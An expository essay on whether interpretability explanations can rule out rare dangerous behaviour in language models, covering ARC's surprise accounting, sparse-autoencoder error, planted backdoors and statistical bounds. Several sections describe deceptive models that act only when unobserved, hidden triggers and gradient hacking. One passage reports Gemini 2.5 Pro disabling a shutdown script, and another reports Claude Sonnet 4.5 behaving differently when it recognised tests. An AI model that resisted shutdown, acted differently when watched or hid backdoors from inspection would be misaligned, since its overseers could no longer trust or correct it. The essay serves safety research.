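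The old 23-bit explanation still describes the old gates correctly, but it no longer accounts for the output. Under the default assumption, the new branch would be TRUE only half the time, so "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" would again carry about 241 bits of surprise. Explaining why the branch is nearly always TRUE removes that surprise and takes about 16 more bits by the same counting. The resulting explanation correctly predicts that one output in 256 is FALSE, so the evaluator learns that there is an exception without having seen it. If the branch combined 40 inputs instead of eight, the evaluator could use similar reasoning to find an exception of about one in a trillion, which is too rare to find by random sampling.

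This works because every output passes through the branch, so explaining the ordinary outputs requires explaining why the branch doesn't change them. It can fail if the default assumption already makes the exception look negligible. Suppose a harmful mechanism acts only when two features are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. Without evidence that the features are connected, the natural estimate is that both are active on one input in a trillion. But if an attacker has arranged for the same phrase to activate both, the true rate is one in a million.

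A random sample of 100,000 inputs would probably contain no case of either feature. The model's good behavior on that sample is about equally unsurprising with or without the connection, so including the connection adds bits to the explanation and removes almost none from the surprise. The explanation with the lowest total therefore leaves it out and understates the risk a millionfold. Surprise accounting has the same weakness as description length. The missing connection is visible in the weights, but someone optimizing the score has no reason to look for it.

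Approximation can also hide an exception. An explanation of a large network might treat thousands of weak connections as noise that cancels out and be correct on nearly every input. An attacker could choose those connections so that their effects cancel on ordinary text but add up on one trigger phrase. The explanation would then predict the loss very accurately but miss the trigger.

Hilton has suggested a two-stage search that might help. Researchers would first find the best explanation of the model's overall loss, which should capture much of the model's mechanism. They would then adjust the explanation using an objective that concentrates on the rare behavior. This objective would favor explanations that include the connection between the two features, but someone would have to specify the behavior first. Hilton added that, for events too rare to sample, ARC was also considering objectives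 other than surprise accounting.

A more basic difficulty is that the exception might be undetectable by any feasible analysis of the finished weights. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch training and record new structure as it enters the weights.

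Watching training would also help with parameters that someone has selected for an unusual chance result. In an example from ARC, a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be far from what its structure suggests. The weights contain no pattern that explains the difference. An observer of the search would know that the algorithm had picked an unusual case, but couldn't give a short proof to someone who had only the weights, so that person would have to take the observer's word. An evaluator who receives only the finished weights can't watch training.

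### Bits of optimization and full understanding

An explanation with a low total surprise might still be incomplete, so researchers need a way to tell when to stop looking. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post that accompanied a collection of tiny trained models, counts a model as fully understood once an explanation's total surprise has fallen to the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, applies 10 bits of optimization, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the optimization.

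The Boolean circuit meets the standard. Hilton chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation. This fixed 21 binary choices, seven for the gates and 14 for the places where a NOT could go. The final OR gate and the matching pair of inputs to it add two more bits, for 23 bits of selection. The total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

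This standard doesn't weight behavior by frequency. If inserting a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) took 1,000 bits of optimization, all of them count, whether the trigger appears in half of inputs or one in a trillion. An explanation that covers only the model's ordinary performance would fall 1,000 bits short, which would show that something else had also shaped the weights. Detecting a backdoor this way requires the explanation's total to match the bits of optimization, because a low total alone could just mean that the explanation omits the backdoor. ARC therefore expects to build explanations in parallel with training, so that they account for everything that optimized the model, "including any possible backdoors".

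In practice, the shortfall would be very hard to see because the model is so large, even though the backdoor's rarity no longer makes it look small. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain at most 128 billion bits of information, and a 1,000-bit backdoor is less than one part in a hundred million of that. Researchers would have to explain almost everything else, and know how much optimization the training had applied, before a gap of 1,000 bits would be meaningful.

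### Evidence from tiny models

The AlgZoo models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC studied three of them closely. Each is a recurrent network whose task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates a small set of internal values. For these models, an explanation means a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which is deduced from the weights instead of from test runs.

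The smallest of the three models has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It fails on about one in 13,000 random inputs. An evaluator who ran a thousand tests would probably see no failures, but ARC derived the failure rate from the weights.

The derivation starts with the difference between the model's two output scores, whose sign determines its answer. Because of the network's simple structure, this difference has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, the model would be perfect only if the coefficients were exactly equal. They are equal to within about one part in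 $2^{11}$, so the boundary between the model's two answers lies at a slight angle to the correct line. The model fails on the thin wedges between the two lines, which contain about one in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$ inputs, or one in 13,000. The measured failure rate is very close to this.

In ARC's surprise accounting, the explanation takes 14 bits to check the signs of all 10 parameters and whether four of them exceed 1 in magnitude, 4 bits to compare the coefficients in the four safe regions, and about 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimization that selected the model, and is relatively comfortable calling the explanation a full understanding. The analysis also led to a way to set the weights by hand so that the model never fails.

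This is the best evidence that an explanation of good average performance can reveal a rare failure. The explanation gives the failure's rate and the inputs that cause it, and more than half of its bits describe the near-equality responsible. But this failure comes from slightly imprecise weights, and nobody planted it. The method also covers every region of the input space, so it can't miss an exception. That isn't feasible for much deeper models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the bits needed to check them would soon far exceed the bits in the weights.

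The next model has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries between its parts to avoid checking every region separately. Estimating its accuracy this way was about as efficient as random sampling. They believe they more or less fully understand the model, but they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller model. The analysis let them build a version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

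The third model has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for features in it, as they would in a larger network. They found that five of the 16 internal neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. Most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the errors from approximating them grow as the neurons become more complex. The researchers used the idea of leaving out one position to build a 22-neuron model by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their design, so they still don't fully know how the trained model does the task.

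ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of the model's accuracy. The model has 432 parameters and errs on about one input in 21, and researchers can't yet predict that rate from its weights as efficiently as random sampling can measure it. ARC says matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough, and full understanding would be harder still. Current methods are therefore a long way from ruling out a one-in-a-million error in a language model.

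Researchers have since made progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of fully connected layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates for these networks that significantly outperform random sampling when the layers are wide. But the networks are untrained, so they contain no learned mechanisms or backdoors. They test the default assumptions of a heuristic explanation, but not whether researchers can find the structure that training adds.

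Christiano's case for continuing depends on two claims. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained models and using them to answer questions that sampling can't.

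## Whether dangerous behavior could sit in the residual

The argument that a well-explained model might still be dangerous has three premises:

1. An explanation can have a tiny average residual and still miss a rare decisive behavior.
2. The residual contains real structure from the model, as opposed to noise or damage caused by the ablation that researchers use to measure it.
3. The machinery of the dangerous behavior is rarely active, so someone can explain the common case without coming across it.

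If all three are true, a dangerous behavior could go unnoticed in the residual of an explanation with an excellent score. This matters most for "enumerative safety", which interpretability researcher Sam Marks describes as a plan that relies on interpretability being exhaustive and highly accurate. He thinks this plan explains much of the early excitement about SAEs, but he doubts that an exhaustive account of a model is much more valuable than an approximate one. The problem matters less to someone who shares that doubt.

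### How little of a model a high score requires

The first premise holds because the metric is an average, so a behavior with frequency $p$ adds only $p\Delta$ to the residual in loss. A high score can also leave much more than one rare behavior unexplained.

*Dmitry's Koan*, a post about how precisely anyone can interpret a network, gives an extreme example. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences. The post claims that such a model, using sequences of up to three or four tokens, explains almost all the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model if the baseline is an untrained transformer. "Almost all" is probably generous. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 nats. If the n-gram model's loss is 4 nats and Llama's is 2, the n-gram model achieves 79% of Llama's reduction in loss, which is still a lot for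 a model that looks back only three tokens.

This problem may be worse in larger models. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, conjectures that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its outputs a lot, while GPT-4 might still get the most common predictions roughly right with the remaining 5%. The same KL divergence would then correspond to far more missing circuitry in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If he is right, the amount of unexplained structure could grow from one generation of models to the next even if the score stays at 98%.

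Frequency can also affect how researchers grade the features they find. In a common automated test, a language model writes a description of each feature, and the grade depends on how well the description predicts where the feature fires. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommend reporting an average of these grades weighted by how often each feature fires, alongside the plain average. With the plain average alone, an SAE could score well by combining a huge number of trivial features with a few unreadable ones that do all the reconstruction. But if the only feature nobody could interpret fired once in a million tokens, it would hardly change the weighted average, even if it belonged to a dangerous mechanism.

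### What SAE error contains

A small residual would be less worrying if it were only noise. It might also be a side effect of the measurement. Replacing the model's activations with a reconstruction could push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and later layers might then fail for reasons unrelated to any missing feature.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, review evidence on this second possibility. Wes Gurnee had found that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies instead compared the errors with changes along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the excess disappeared. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as similar-sized changes between activations the model actually produces, which makes it less likely that the loss is mainly a peculiar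 kind of damage.

Engels and colleagues then tested how much structure the error has. They ran the language models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded about 247,000 activations. For each activation $x$, they computed the error $x-\hat{x}$ left by a publicly released SAE. They fit a linear map from $x$ to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. If the error were noise unrelated to $x$, the map would not predict it.

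The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear probe, which predicted only the error's squared length, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that squared length. Shrinkage could explain some of this predictability, since the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But an error due to shrinkage alone would point in the same direction as $x$, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity with $x$ of only about 0.5.

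Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into a part the linear map predicts and a part it doesn't. A feature missing from the dictionary should mostly belong to the linear part. If a feature lies along direction $d$ and few other features overlap with it, a linear map can measure how strongly it is firing by projecting $x$ onto $d$. The nonlinear part must come from something else, such as a nonlinear combination of features.

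Several tests supported this division:

- The length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from $x$. The length of a sum of nearly perpendicular features should be easy to predict, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features.
- New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. The features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points easier to interpret.
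- Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the model's predictions depend on both.

The two parts differ only modestly, but how each changes with the size of the SAE may matter more. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, the linear part shrank as the SAE grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. If these trends continue, no SAE of this kind, however large, will remove the whole residual.

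Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but used a slower search to choose the coefficients. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network could predict only about 6 to 10% of the total error.

SAE error has structure and the model uses some of it, so the second premise is true in general. But these measurements are also averages over ordinary text, so they provide very little evidence about rare behavior. The 97,000 test activations have about a 9% chance of including any examples of a one-in-a-million behavior.

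Artificial data can show which features an SAE misses, because the researchers choose the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial activations. Combinations of other dictionary entries may preserve some of the remaining 91%, so not all of them are necessarily in the residual.

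### A safety-relevant concept in the error

Smith and colleagues tested directly whether SAE reconstructions lose information that matters for safety. They wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even when the request came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. They labeled a harmful request "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked.

They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They made the formatting consistent to keep the probes from telling the two datasets apart by details such as closing brackets.

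They also built cases in which the wording was misleading. Some harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous task, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the final test had 3,850.

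A probe trained on the model's own activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 in the final test. Smith and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it did worse (see table).

| SAE | Training data | Similar test data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
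|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstruction seems to keep nearly everything the probe needs. When the prompts change, the loss is more than 15 times larger for both SAEs. An evaluator who tested only on data like the training set would have concluded that the residual contained nothing relevant to harmful intent.

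Probes limited to a few SAE features also did worse. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features could, and it was nearly perfect on similar test data, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's basic concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of their directions. It may also represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal, so a probe may rely on those cues instead.

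Marks objects that probes limited to a few features don't test whether a decomposition is complete. He expects that even a complete SAE might not give such probes an advantage over ordinary ones. He thinks the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. In that case, a fairer test would be whether the SAE helps predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

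Marks's objection is strong against the few-feature probes but doesn't apply to the probes on full reconstructions. If an SAE missed nothing, $\hat{x}$ would equal $x$, and a probe on $\hat{x}$ would perform identically to a probe on $x$. The gap of 0.048 therefore comes from the residual, but it doesn't show whether the residual contains a whole missing concept or many small distortions.

Other work agrees that reconstruction quality is a limited guide. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study from 2025, found that SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* defends SAEs, arguing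 that most such evaluations use clean labels and data with little distribution shift, which could underrate SAEs in real use. However, the DeepMind test did include a large shift, and its SAEs did worst under it.

This result shows that the residual can contain part of something relevant to safety. But harmful intent is a common concept, and the researchers had thousands of labeled examples of it. Whether the residual can also contain a whole mechanism that almost never runs depends on the third premise.

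### A deceiver that waits for its chance

In an online discussion of loss recovered, an alignment researcher described a hypothetical misaligned superintelligence that acts like a helpful assistant except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would recover 100% of the loss on any evaluation text without such a situation, but using the system would still be fatal. To detect this system, an explanation would have to cover the inputs on which the system stops acting like an assistant. Since nobody knows which inputs those are, the researcher concluded that the explanation would have to explain all the loss on all possible inputs.

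The one exception the researcher allowed is to run the explanation instead of the system. A program built only from a description of the helpful assistant has no takeover branch. Running the explanation is far from practical, though. GPT-4 got much worse when Gao and colleagues spliced in a single SAE, even though the rest of the network was still the original, unexplained one.

Others in the discussion replied that a high score is harder to get than the example suggests. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" gives no probabilities for the next token, so it can't recover any loss until someone turns it into a working predictor. Anyone who did that in terms people can understand would have made real progress. The researcher agreed and narrowed the claim, saying that loss recovered might be a good measure of progress in interpretability but isn't enough for a guarantee.

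The reply is weaker for tasks where people already know a good algorithm. Someone could write a sorting program that matches a network's outputs perfectly without learning how the network sorts. For these tasks, the replies recommended a method such as causal scrubbing, which checks whether the parts of the explanation correspond to parts of the model. In an example from a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the hypothesis divides quicksort into several steps but the model uses merge sort. Causal scrubbing's activation swaps will then disrupt the model, and the hypothesis will fail.

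The most important reply was that researchers who explained 99.9% of a model's loss on its training distribution would probably understand almost everything interesting that training put into the model. The explanation would have to be in terms people can really understand, and researchers would have to check that it corresponds to the model's internals. In typical accounts of deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training to serve some other goal, and on a fairly large fraction of inputs it thinks about whether to defect. The explanation would therefore probably have to include that thinking. One participant expected the resulting circuit to contain a node for "can I take over the world".

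According to this reply, the third premise is false because the reasoning behind the rare deceptive act is common. How that reasoning affects ordinary outputs determines whether an explanation of the loss has to include it.

In one scenario, the model is helpful because it has worked out that being helpful is currently its best strategy. Its good behavior depends on that reasoning, so overwriting the reasoning would change the model's ordinary outputs and raise the loss. An explanation that left out the reasoning would therefore score poorly.

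In another version, the model is helpful by default, and a separate check for opportunities overrides that default when it finds one. The check runs on every input, and its result is almost always negative. An explanation that omits the check predicts every ordinary output correctly. It would probably also pass causal scrubbing. Because the explanation treats the check as irrelevant, causal scrubbing would replace the check's result with its result on another random input, which would almost certainly also be negative.

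Even so, the check might be visible in the activations. Its intermediate steps, such as an estimate of how closely people are monitoring the model, would vary across ordinary inputs. They would therefore add to the variance, and an SAE would train on many examples of them. Someone reading the dictionary might find a feature for being unobserved. Explaining the activations is therefore more likely to reveal this deceiver than explaining the loss. The steps could still be faint enough to miss, though, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' two-task networks.

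A deceiver could also do its reasoning once, during training, and end up with a fixed rule such as "act when this message appears". It would then not need to reason about defection on ordinary inputs, and the third premise would apply again.

The person who proposed the 99.9% figure acknowledged that the remaining 0.1% could be the part that matters. They also made an exception for anything that entered the model by a route other than ordinary training. One such route is a planted backdoor. Another is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training to preserve or insert something. The claim about "almost everything interesting that training put in" doesn't cover either of these. (Mechanistic anomaly detection takes a different approach and tries to flag new behavior when it occurs, without first understanding the model's internals.)

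### Rarely used facts and rare outputs

A rarely used fact fits the three premises better than the strategic deceiver. Suppose a model has learned one obscure step in making a nerve agent. The general machinery for recalling facts runs all the time, but the part that stores this fact matters only when the topic comes up. Researchers could explain in detail how the model looks up facts without discovering that it knows this one. This could easily happen, since even Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had no features for some London boroughs.

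Missing a fact like this matters mainly for safety claims about what a model knows, and much less for claims about what it will try to do. An evaluator who suspects that the model knows the step can also ask about it, or fine-tune the model to answer if it refuses, so the fact is hidden only from someone who doesn't know what to ask.

The third premise can also fail completely when machinery that the model commonly uses produces a rare and harmful output. ARC's smallest AlgZoo model is a clear example, since it uses all its parts on every input and its rare failures come from two coefficients that aren't quite equal.

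ARC's explanation revealed those failures only because it was precise enough. A slightly simpler explanation that treated the coefficients as equal would identify every part correctly and predict the right answer on more than 99.99% of inputs. But because of that approximation, it would wrongly imply that the model never fails.

The same applies if a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to any given prompt. The computation that assigns this probability also assigns probabilities to ordinary replies, so it runs every time. Looking for a component that is usually inactive wouldn't help. Researchers would have to explain both the model's small probabilities and its large ones accurately.

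### What backdoored models show

The third premise seems most plausible for a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, the mechanism that responds to it should be inactive there. Researchers can test this by planting backdoors.

The behavior is hard to see without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests on 75 models that researchers had trained to produce a fixed response only when a trigger was present. When they gave each model 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 of the models never produced the response, and none produced it more than five times. An evaluator who tested one of these models on 1,000 clean prompts would have about a 21% chance of seeing the planted response. Seeing none would suggest only that the rate is below about 0.3%, a bound much too high to support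 a one-in-a-million claim.

The accidental responses followed a pattern. They came from 20 prompts, six of which triggered more than one model, and some recurred across different base models. Most of the prompts asked the model to transform a given input, such as by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. An evaluator might therefore find some backdoors sooner by testing unusual kinds of task than by sampling more ordinary text.

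A backdoor can also respond to more than its planned trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a trigger made backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests. The trigger worked about equally well at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, and different trigger words also worked. More inputs activate a backdoor like this than its designer intended, so a search has more ways to find it.

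A backdoored model's internal activity may look normal even when the trigger is present. The researchers compared activations at four depths and found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its activations toward those of harmless requests and away from those of other harmful ones. This suggests that the backdoor works partly by making the model treat the harmful request as harmless, so that the model answers it using the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary requests. An explanation of those mechanisms could be entirely correct without mentioning the backdoor.

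Several studies have examined the internals of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Certain trigger words make a model continue an English prompt in another language in up to 99% of attempts. The studies relied mainly on activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to find which ones change the output.

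*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The attention heads that carried the trigger's effect overlapped substantially with the heads that handle the output language in ordinary text. The backdoor mostly reused existing parts of the model instead of forming separate ones.

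*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that many attention heads process the trigger words in order and combine them into a representation at the last position of the prompt. The whole circuit passes through that single position before it changes the output language.

Therefore, only some of this machinery is specific to the trigger. The heads that handle the output language are active on ordinary text, so a good explanation of ordinary behavior should include them. But the combination that identifies the trigger occurs only when the trigger words appear together. An explanation of ordinary behavior would show that something in the model can switch the output language, and roughly where it is, but not that a secret phrase activates it. If the planted behavior were sabotage, the same kind of explanation might show only how the model writes ordinary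 code.

SAEs can capture some of the rare behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on the Gaperon models and found features that respond to the triggers. The most useful features were in the residual stream at the bottleneck that the earlier circuit analysis had identified. Removing selected features there suppressed the language switch, and activating trigger-related features made the model switch languages on prompts without a trigger, mainly to French. Disrupting the whole bottleneck can also weaken the trigger's effect, but it damages the model's normal abilities.

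These trigger features were in the SAE's dictionary, so at least part of this backdoor was not in the residual. The result also suggests that an evaluator could search for a backdoor without having the trigger, by activating each feature in turn on ordinary prompts and looking for unexpected behavior. This would work only if the dictionary contained the right feature, which is less likely for a trigger that rarely occurs in the SAE's training text. Searching a large dictionary would also produce many strange outputs unrelated to a backdoor.

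The evidence from Gaperon is encouraging but comes from an easy setting. The researchers knew the trigger words, so they could compare runs with and without them and see which parts of the model behaved differently. An evaluator searching for a secret trigger has only runs without it. Switching languages is also a simple behavior, the model already had the mechanisms for it, and the developers had no need to hide the change from anyone inspecting the weights. A determined attacker might hide a backdoor much better. Theoretical results in cryptography indicate that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant one that no feasible test will detect.

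## How small a residual a safety claim needs

An undetectable backdoor would defeat the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous. Many useful safety claims are weaker than that, and a weaker claim can tolerate a larger residual. For some dangerous behavior X, an evaluator might make any of these claims:

- an absence claim: the model has no mechanism for X
- a rate claim: X occurs less often than some rate $r$
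- an evidence claim: here is evidence that this model does X

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. At present, he writes, people discover a jailbreak only by finding one that works. A claim that all jailbreaks are blocked is an absence claim.

An evidence claim doesn't need a complete explanation of the model. The unexplained part can change what a discovered mechanism means, but it can't make the mechanism disappear. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in activation space from a single pair of contrasting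 prompts and subtracted it to weaken the model's awareness of being tested. The rate then rose to about 8%.

The researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model, and they didn't need to. But they had to rule out the possibility that the subtraction itself had caused the bad behavior, for instance because the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind's team doubts this happened but lists it as an important thing to check.

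Evidence can also show that a model's suspicious behavior has an innocent explanation. In another of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explained the behavior in one setting, but it couldn't show how often the model would resist shutdown elsewhere.

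### From a mean KL divergence to a rate

An evaluator can support a rate claim by calculating how often the explanation predicts X, then using the residual to bound how far the model's actual rate of X can be from that prediction. KL divergence suits the second step because it is never negative.

Let $D(s)$ be the KL divergence between the model and the explanation on input $s$, and let $\varepsilon$ be its mean over the evaluation distribution. If $D$ is at least $\delta$ on a share $q$ of inputs, those inputs alone contribute at least $q\delta$ to the mean. The share therefore can't exceed $\varepsilon/\delta$, a result known as Markov's inequality:

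$$P(D \ge \delta) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If the model is certain to do X on some input and the explanation gives X a probability below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, then $D$ exceeds the threshold of $\delta = 5$ nats on that input. With a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the explanation can be this badly wrong on at most 0.2% of inputs. That bound, one input in 500, is far too high for most safety claims. Lowering it to one in a billion would require a mean of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats.

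These figures apply to whole replies if X takes a whole reply to carry out. The KL divergence between two distributions over replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies sampled from the model. For replies of 1,000 tokens, a mean of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats per reply is $5 \times 10^{-12}$ nats per token.

Markov's inequality doesn't help with rare outputs. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million harmful reply, the divergence was about $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ nats on every prompt, so no prompt comes near the threshold of 5.

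A different inequality covers this case. KL divergence can't grow when someone lumps all outputs together into "X" and "not X", and the divergence between two averages can't exceed the average divergence. So if the model does X at an overall rate $a$ and the explanation predicts a rate $b$, then

$$a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the explanation predicts X once in a billion inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model's true rate could still be as high as 0.08%. Keeping the true rate below one in a million would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Both inequalities give roughly the same tolerance, a mean divergence only a few times larger than the rate in the claim.

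Differences in loss give no such bound, because they can cancel. An explanation could be 9.9 nats worse than the model on 1% of tokens and still recover 100% of the loss by being 0.1 nats better on the other 99%. Averaging the absolute differences would stop the cancellation, but the result would still depend only on the tokens that came next in the text. Measuring the loss on text the model generates is better, because the expected difference in loss at each position then equals the KL divergence there, which can't be negative.

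Both inequalities also require the true mean, and a sample can badly underestimate it. After a million inputs with no large error, roughly three inputs in a million could still have one. If the divergence on those inputs were 20 nats, they would add $6 \times 10^{-5}$ nats to the mean. Showing that the mean is below $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats would then take about 12 billion inputs, even if no divergence could exceed 20 nats. Evaluators could avoid the sampling by deducing the mean from the weights, but ARC can't yet do this as efficiently as sampling for its 432-parameter model. (Some work on circuits bounds a percentile of the error instead of using its mean.)

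### When deployment differs from evaluation

A bound that holds on the evaluation distribution may fail in deployment. If deployment makes any input at most $W$ times likelier than it was in evaluation, the mean divergence can grow by at most a factor of $W$. The share of badly wrong inputs is then at most

$$\frac{W\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $W = 1{,}000$, a bound of one in a billion becomes one in a million. To keep the original bound, the explanation would have to be a thousand times more accurate.

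$W$ can be very large even when two kinds of text look alike, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 1,000-token prompt is 1% more likely in deployment, the whole prompt is about 21,000 times more likely.

Attackers can make $W$ larger still. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs once in a trillion evaluation inputs, and an attacker puts it in one of every thousand requests. The phrase is now a billion times more likely than in evaluation, so a bound of one in a billion no longer rules anything out. If the trigger has zero probability under the evaluation distribution, as with a future date, no finite $W$ exists and the mean doesn't measure behavior on that trigger.

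The factor $W$ is a worst case that applies in full only if exactly the inputs that the explanation gets wrong are more common in deployment. This may be very pessimistic for ordinary users, but attackers look for those inputs.

### Testing without an explanation

An evaluator can also support a rate claim by running the model many times and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if no failures occur, $p$ is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The table compares this with the mean KL divergence that Markov's inequality requires.

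| Highest acceptable share of inputs | Mean KL divergence needed, $\delta = 5$ (nats) | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3,000 |
| One in a million | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| One in a billion | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3 billion |

Distribution shift affects both methods. If $W$ is 1,000, the explanation needs a mean a thousand times smaller and the test needs a thousand times more trials.

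Testing has a clear advantage for rare inputs. Supporting the one-in-a-billion claim takes 3 billion trials, while establishing the mean KL divergence by sampling takes 12 billion inputs. Testing also needs no explanation of the model, but it needs a reliable way to recognize X, since unnoticed failures would be counted as successes.

Software engineers ran into the limits of failure-free testing decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the $3/n$ rule, one copy of such a system would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record proves. Someone with no other information who has watched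 a program run for $t$ hours without failure should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t}{t+t'}$$

of surviving another $t'$ hours. The odds of another failure-free run of the same length are therefore only even. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that proofs, structural models or experience with similar software could make up the difference.

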